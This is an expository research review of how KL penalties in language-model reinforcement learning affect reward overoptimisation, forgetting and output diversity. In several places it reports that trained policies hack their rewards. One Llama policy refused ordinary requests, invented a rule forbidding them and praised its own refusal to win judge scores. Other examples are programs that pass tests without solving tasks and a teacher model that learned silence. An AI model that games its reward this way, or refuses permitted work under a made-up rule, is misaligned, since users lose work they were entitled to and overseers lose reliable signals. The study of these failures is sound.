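Ziegler and colleagues intended the penalty to keep a policy to outputs that its reward model scores accurately. To test whether it does, researchers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. Human ratings are the natural choice, but they are expensive, so most experiments use a stronger model's ratings instead.

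### Reward overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

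Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d).

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the strength of the penalty.) The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

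Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the d at which gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and gold reward returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and gold reward returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, training settled at a lower KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was no higher than without one. They compare the effect to stopping training early.

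The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL. This fits the theory, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL from the reference. The penalty discourages changes that add KL without adding proxy reward, but it does not distinguish gains that reflect real improvement from gains that come from errors in the proxy.

Stopping early is still useful if training stops before the gold reward peaks. But the proxy reward keeps rising past that peak, so a developer who sees only the proxy can't choose the right β. Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data raised the gold reward that training could reach, whereas the penalty only affected where on the gold reward curve training ended.

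Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, so their runs without the penalty were still somewhat restrained.

### A language model as the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller language models as judges to predict these scores, then used the judges' scores as the reward in GRPO.

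The largest judge that scored responses without reasoning first had 14 billion parameters, and its scores agreed closely with the gold standard on existing responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against it still learned to get nearly the maximum score from it while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against this judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking.

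This is good evidence that the values of β developers commonly use can fail, but weaker evidence about KL penalties in general. The sweep covered one judge and one policy. The penalty was in the GRPO loss, where the usual K3 estimator restrains large moves only weakly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which can weaken the penalty further. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of only 0.01 on the judge's scale. A large enough β would have to prevent the hacking, since the policy would hardly move.

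Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores, but the Llama policy did so by exploiting errors in the gold standard too. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. This policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A rising gold score can therefore itself be a product of reward hacking. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

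### Rewards that only pass or fail

A verifiable reward can also contain errors, for example when a program passes the tests without solving the problem. Suppose 10% of the programs a reference policy writes are correct, 1% are incorrect but pass the tests, and the rest fail. The reward is 1 for a program that passes and 0 otherwise.

The penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so for any β, one in eleven passing programs is a hack, as in the reference. At β = 0.1 nearly all programs pass, which raises hacks from 1% of all outputs to 9%.

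A KL penalty can lead to more or less hacking than training without one, because unpenalised training might drift either toward programs that solve the task or toward programs that pass by exploiting the tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training alone reduced hacking. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

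### Rare but enormous errors

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues work out the case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in gold reward, however far optimisation goes. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops being useful.

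*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The paper treats the proxy as true quality plus an error, and considers how the error is distributed over responses from the reference policy. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that the error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

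Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference. Consider a new policy that gives such outputs a total probability of 0.0001 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward is higher by at least 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. Its KL divergence from the reference is about

0.0001 · log(0.0001/10⁻¹²) − 0.0001 = 0.0017.

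The policy gains at least 100 points of proxy reward with a KL of about 0.002, while 99.99% of its outputs are no better than before. The KL can be even smaller if the policy chooses rarer outputs. Producing outputs with reward errors above 100 million one time in a million also adds at least 100 points, with a KL of about 0.00002.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive KL limit, some policy meets both. The formula for the penalised optimum also does not apply in this case, because it requires the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference to be finite. This average is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

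Suppose instead that the error is light-tailed, exceeding t with probability exp(−t). Errors above 1,000,000 are then so rare that producing them 0.01% of the time requires a KL of about 100, rather than 0.002. With a KL of 0.0017, no policy could raise the average error by more than about 0.06. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL always limits the average of a light-tailed quantity. They also show that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy under the penalty grows without limit as β approaches zero.

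Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

A search for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. This sequence was extremely unlikely under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors.

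These measurements make the extreme scenario unlikely for those two models, and a bounded reward rules it out. But a bound causes problems when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either, because the error may depend on the response's quality. The judge's scores in the previous experiment could not exceed 9, yet the policies still exploited them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence also explains Gao and colleagues' curves.

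In one constructed case, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but has a random error with standard deviation 2 for mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the score required for selection rises, the average quality of the selected responses therefore ends up no better than it was without selection.

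### Adding a chi-squared penalty

KL barely registers the policy in the heavy-tailed example because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The new policy makes the extreme outputs 100 million times as likely, but the logarithm of 100 million is only 18. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref − 1)² ].

For the same policy it is about 0.0001²/10⁻¹² = 10,000. (Some papers include a factor of ½, which gives 5,000.)

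Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this divergence for offline preference learning, where the learner has a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the reference policy. Let e be the error that a reward model trained on these comparisons makes on a response. Its average size under a new policy satisfies

E_π[ |e| ] = E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |e| ] ≤ √C(π) · √E_π_ref[e²],

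where C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref). The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It means that the chi-squared divergence limits how much worse the reward model can become when the policy changes. If its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is 0.01, then after a move with a chi-squared divergence of 10,000 the average error could be as large as 1. A KL of 0.002 gives no warning of this.

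Their algorithm, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimization. DPO's loss contains log(π/π_ref) for each response, and χPO replaces it with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

then clips the difference between the two responses' values. The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because it makes every probability positive, which the DPO derivation requires, but its weight can be very small without affecting their guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared term lowers the most that the optimum can multiply a response's probability from about 22,000 to something on the order of 11.

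A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. Half the time, the reference gives a safe response with a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each, and one of them has a reward of 1. All other responses have a reward of 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response. A learner then cannot tell from the data which one is good, and might guess wrong. The table shows the optimal policies after a wrong guess.

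| Policy | Probability of the bad rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL, β = 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty mostly works here if β is larger, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β makes DPO perform well. Adding a supervised loss on the reference's responses, which is a forward-KL penalty, does not fix the problem either.

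Their guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy π_c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's plain reward falls short of π_c's by at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √( C(π_c) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V is a bound on the reward differences those policies can imply. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the shortfall to ε is therefore proportional to C(π_c)/ε².

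The coverage condition requires C(π_c) to be small, meaning that the reference produces π_c's responses often enough for the data to contain them. Only the comparison policy π_c has to meet this condition, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every candidate policy, including bad ones that the learner might mistake for good ones. Neither method can reliably find an excellent response that is missing from the data.

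The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidates include the optimum of the combined penalty. If β is not suited to π_c, the bound contains C(π_c)² instead of C(π_c). The factor exp(2R) is about 7 when rewards go up to 1 but about 22,000 when they go up to 5.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summaries to a baseline.

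| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. A small β or too much training does far less damage with χPO, partly because χPO stays closer to the reference at the same β.

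### Closeness to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a system close to a model that imitates a person may permit acts the person would refuse. Keeping it close to the behaviour of a trusted person who would never do anything terrible should be safe even if the reward is unreliable, but in practice the reference is only a model trained to imitate people.

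Suppose the person never deletes a customer's files, but the imitator, trained on limited data, gives this action a probability of 1%. KL(person‖imitator) is then about 0.01. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes deletes files and the person never does. Training the imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but these two constraints don't limit KL(policy‖person).

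More data should make the imitator behave more like the person in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about unfamiliar ones. Their ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, then predicts actions that maximise the reward. If this switch adds k bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the first. Data from before E cannot change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

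A policy can therefore wait for E and pursue near-maximal reward from then on, with a total KL divergence of about k bits. This divergence is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it does not depend on how long the policy continues or how the person would actually behave. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the divergence extremely slowly.

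They also looked for this pattern in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The original model was the reference. The researchers couldn't find a fixed β that worked, because either the penalty stopped having much effect once the policy found a high reward, or the policy never learned anything. They instead limited the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20.

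With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the reference also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the trained teachers 89% of the time at a limit of 20 and 85% at a limit of 10.

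A policy with a KL of 10 from the reference model can always produce a pattern that the model produces only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the policy had probably moved further from human behaviour than its KL from the model suggests. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total KL, although the KL per token was lower. The average KL per token can therefore be low even when a single high-KL decision changes the rest of the conversation.

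The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple, and switching to it added little KL penalty, but its simplicity didn't come from maximising the reward, as it does for the theorem's policies. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and today's language models may behave differently from it in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about a person's behaviour assigns to it. These probabilities may sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay close to the person's behaviour, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute the reference.

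### Distance and direction

Not every other restraint can safely replace the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that uses no reference model. At the same learning rate, training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, while training with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimised at every strength tested. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, even extremely tight PPO clipping did not stop the policy from drifting and overoptimising. The KL penalty limited the total drift, although the result was sensitive to β.

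*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but penalises a move toward better answers as much as an equally large move toward errors in the reward model. In its experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, raising β kept the policy closer to the reference but also restricted exploration. A method that suppressed updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak in gold reward at a moderate KL. Ackermann and colleagues pursue a similar aim with gradient regularisation and reference resets.

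*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward itself, since a policy kept closer to the reference still maximises the same faulty proxy. One way to do this is to keep collecting human comparisons during training, as Ziegler and colleagues tried. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b · d · log k to the final gold reward. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

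## Does the penalty preserve earlier abilities and varied output?

Researchers also hoped that the KL penalty would preserve a model's earlier abilities and the variety of its answers.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught the OpenVLA robot model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

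Dozens of runs with different settings allowed comparisons between models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on tests of earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model, KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task's prompts. The researchers studied it most closely in a small network first trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on only the digits. In this second stage, the network had to tell even digits from odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. A curve based on forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing,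 compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%.

Many policies can be perfectly accurate on such a task. Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the network initially answers "4" with probability 0.3, "8" with 0.15, "2" with 0.05 and an odd digit half the time. Removing the odd answers and scaling up the rest gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reverse KL from the starting policy is log 2, or 0.69. Training on a dataset that labels every such image "2" also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a KL of log 20, or 3.0.

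Reinforcement learning tends toward the closer solution because it samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, this process ends at the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy among those that always answer correctly. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, which is generally not true of neural networks, so the result suggests how they will behave but doesn't guarantee it.

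Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in learning from wrong answers. To separate the effect of learning from wrong answers from the effect of training on the model's own answers, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting and KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model during training | Yes | Low |
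| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The model during training | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed dataset | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference-learning method | Fixed datasets | Yes | High |

Training on answers from the current model (on-policy data) kept the KL low, whether or not the method used wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning could also keep the KL low if its dataset was close enough to the starting model. On the digit task, training on labels chosen to minimise the KL led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

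### Training with and without the penalty

On-policy training can therefore keep the measured KL low without an explicit penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a penalty helps. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown. For the two larger models, the table shows the accuracy gained on the new task and the average accuracy lost on others, in percentage points. The GRPO runs used a penalty with β = 0.05.

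| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

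Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) left the balance of gains and losses about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. How recently the model had written its training data mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

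KL predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. GRPO always had the lowest KL for a given model and task, but KL values were hard to compare between tasks. A small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while a small Qwen model fine-tuned on its own earlier answers to knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

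### Drift on old prompts

Both studies taught each model a single new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026) taught five tasks in sequence to Qwen models that take both images and text. The tasks covered medicine, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The researchers chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

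| Training | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after all five | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but still a lot. Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty does not reliably help, because across three model sizes it always reduced how well the models learned new tasks and did not consistently raise their final accuracy. On this model, however, it raised final accuracy by 3.7 points.

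Their explanation is that training computes the penalty on the wrong prompts. A run on financial charts penalises changes in how the model answers questions about charts, and a change in how it answers medical questions costs nothing. Let π_old be the policy after an earlier task. If the rewards on that task span a range B and responses have H tokens, then the change in average reward on it is at most

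B · √( (H/2) · D ),

where D is the average per-token value of KL(π_old‖π). The average has to cover the old task's prompts and the text that the old policy writes in response. Multiplying D by H gives the KL for a whole response, so this is the same limit that Aminian and colleagues used for recommenders, scaled by B.

The bound is loose for long responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1, but a D of 0.01 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible. The bound still shows which KL to control, and it fits the InstructGPT results, where mixing in pretraining text restored old scores better than making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger.

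Developers often can't keep old data, so CPO limits changes to the weights instead of relying on that data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises moving them during later tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.15, so the choice of weights matters. CPO also kept the KL on old tasks well below GSPO's, as expected if the explanation is correct.

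A penalty also stops working when its training stage ends. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train models to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved away from their state before fine-tuning. A penalty in the first stage only keeps the safe model close to the model it started from, and does not make its behaviour robust to later training.

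FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all policies within a given KL divergence of the current one. This is equivalent to replacing the average reward with −λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)], which gives low rewards more weight. At λ = 0.25, a policy that always receives a reward of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability scores only 0.17. After training on mathematics and then on code, FRPO models had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than GRPO models.

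### How much variety the optimum keeps

Losing variety is a different problem. Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few of the many good responses it could give. The formula for the penalised optimum shows how much of this to expect even if training works perfectly. For two responses to the same prompt,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the responses keep the same probability ratio as under the reference. If one of two correct proofs is nine times as likely as the other under the reference, it is also nine times as likely under the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the effect of the difference. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.01, but by only 1.22 at β = 0.5.

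*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. In practice, that probability can be too small to keep output varied. If two responses are equally likely under the reference but their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 produces the lower-reward response about once for every 22,000 times it produces the other.

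GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make a collapsed distribution the optimum. Under the formula, a small β can make the optimal policy nearly certain to choose an output with only slightly higher reward, and when rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps any imbalance in the reference. Better optimisation would only bring the policy closer to the collapsed target, but changing the reward would help. At β = 0.01, giving the rarer proof an extra reward of β log 9, or about 0.022, makes the two proofs equally likely.

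*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If two correct proofs have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and each earns a reward of 1, their rewards become about 1.1 and 10. Training then moves toward probabilities proportional to the original rewards, so equally good proofs become equally common. This also removes any preference the reference policy had for one of the proofs, even one with a good basis such as clearer writing, unless a KL penalty restores part of it.

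### Pass-or-fail rewards

Verifiable rewards usually take only two values, which simplifies the analysis. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) notes that without a penalty, every policy that is always correct has the same expected reward, whether it gives one answer or thousands. The penalty breaks this tie. As its weight β shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, which he calls the filtered model.

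If the reference is correct with probability A, the penalised optimum is correct with probability

μ = A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β)).

A target of 90% correct requires β = 0.23 if A is 10%, and β = 0.45 if A is 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target μ and calculating β from it, since the same β has different effects on different models and on prompts of different difficulty.

With a binary reward, the penalised optimum is at least as likely as the reference to give each correct answer. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, should therefore never fall below the reference's. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which trained models scored below their starting model at large k. Those runs must have lacked a penalty or failed to reach the optimum.

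Dymetman suggests they failed because a language model can easily memorise one correct answer but may be unable to represent the filtered model. When β is 0.01, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves the objective as much as reducing the KL by 1. A policy that repeats one reliable answer can therefore score higher than a more varied policy that makes a few mistakes.

He shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct if the first and last symbols match. The policy can't look back two places, so its choice of the last symbol depends only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. At β = 0.1, the best one gave 000 in 97% of cases. The filtered model would give the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 about half the time.

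The extension to real language models is a qualitative prediction that has not been proved. Collapse also occurred when the policy could look back two places, which let it represent the filtered model, because training at a small β moved quickly toward a single answer. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Another remedy is to train for pass@k directly. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that maximising pass@k with a KL penalty has the same optimum as the ordinary objective with a different β for each prompt:

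β_prompt = β / ( k · (1 − p)^(k−1) ),

where p is the optimal policy's chance of answering that prompt correctly. For k = 4, the penalty is 250 times stronger on a prompt with p = 0.9, but only about a third as strong on one with p = 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts and leaves easy ones closer to the reference. The solution still has the same exponential form for each prompt, so two correct answers at 9 to 1 stay at 9 to 1.

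### Does forward KL prevent collapse?

A common explanation for lost variety is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", while forward KL is "mode-covering". In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO implicitly minimises a reverse KL to a reward-weighted target, so it settles on the first good solution it finds. They argue that forward KL would cover all the good solutions.

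This argument concerns the divergence between the policy and its target, KL(π‖π*) or KL(π*‖π). If the policy can match the target exactly, minimising either one gives the same policy. If the target gives one response 99.99% of the probability, covering the target does not restore variety.

The direction of the KL matters when the policy can't match the target, because minimising forward KL can then leave the policy inaccurate. In Dymetman's three-symbol example, the policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model kept its variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely above the reference's 35%. He also cites experiments with divergences between forward and reverse KL, where moving toward forward KL increased variety but reduced accuracy.

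In simulations by Chen and colleagues, whether reverse or forward KL caused more forgetting depended on the shape of the policy. The target had an old peak, representing earlier knowledge, and a new one for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL as it moved to the new one. When the policy had two peaks, which they consider closer to a language model, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and kept the old peak largely intact under reverse KL. However, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far away.

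Developers could instead reverse the direction of the penalty and use KL(π_ref‖π). This changes the target, and we can compare the old and new targets using Tang and Munos's formula for the new optimum. The table shows the ratio between the probabilities of two responses when they are the only ones possible.

| Rewards and reference | β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
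| Equal rewards, reference 9 to 1 | Any | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Rewards 1 and 0.9, reference 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Rewards 1 and 0.9, reference 1 to 1 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

A forward KL penalty reduces the loss of variety caused by unequal rewards, but at β = 0.01 the better response still has 95% of the probability. The penalty also doesn't correct any imbalance already present in the reference policy.

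Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, improved on GRPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forward KL. DMPO's extra loss is a squared error between two sets of probabilities within each group of sampled responses. The loss also pushes equally rewarded responses toward equal average probability per token, so it changes the target as well as the way of matching it. On a benchmark of hard optimisation problems in text, the solution-quality score rose from 40.1% to 43.9%, but this score doesn't measure how much the solutions vary.

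### When one strategy takes over

Correct answers earn the same reward whichever method produced them, but some methods may succeed more often than others. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies collapse at the level of strategies. It defines a strategy as a group of responses that the same training updates make more or less likely together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups matched recognisable solution methods.

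They prove that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. The proof assumes a very small learning rate and long responses. They also prove that good accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, provided that different questions rarely share an answer, so this result doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests. They argue that together these results explain why accuracy can suddenly collapse late in training.

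They prove in their third theorem that if one strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to β, the penalised optimum puts almost all its probability on that strategy. With four strategies that are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of about 4β gives the best one 95% of the probability.

This conclusion depends on treating each strategy as a single choice with a fixed reward. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time, another 80%, and the reference uses them equally. If the policy can only choose between strategies, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 uses the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. If it can also learn to avoid the failed attempts within each strategy, the optimal policy uses them in a ratio of only 9 to 8. Real training probably falls between these two cases.

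In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed with or without the KL penalty. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has another language model suggest four approaches to each training question and adds a loss that holds back whichever approach is growing fastest relative to the reference. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.3% with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty, and 56.7% with Mesh Learning. The suggested approaches alone did not improve on GRPO. The gain amounts to only about four of the competition's 30 problems, but Mesh Learning also outperformed the other methods on science questions and, where tested, on programming.

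## When do developers drop, weaken or reset the penalty?

*DAPO* (March 2025), by a team led by ByteDance, removes the KL penalty from GRPO when training language models to solve mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning. The developers argue that training on human preferences should adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, but a model learning to reason at length can end up very different, so the restriction is unnecessary. They cite the verifiable reward as a separate advantage because it leaves no reward model to exploit.

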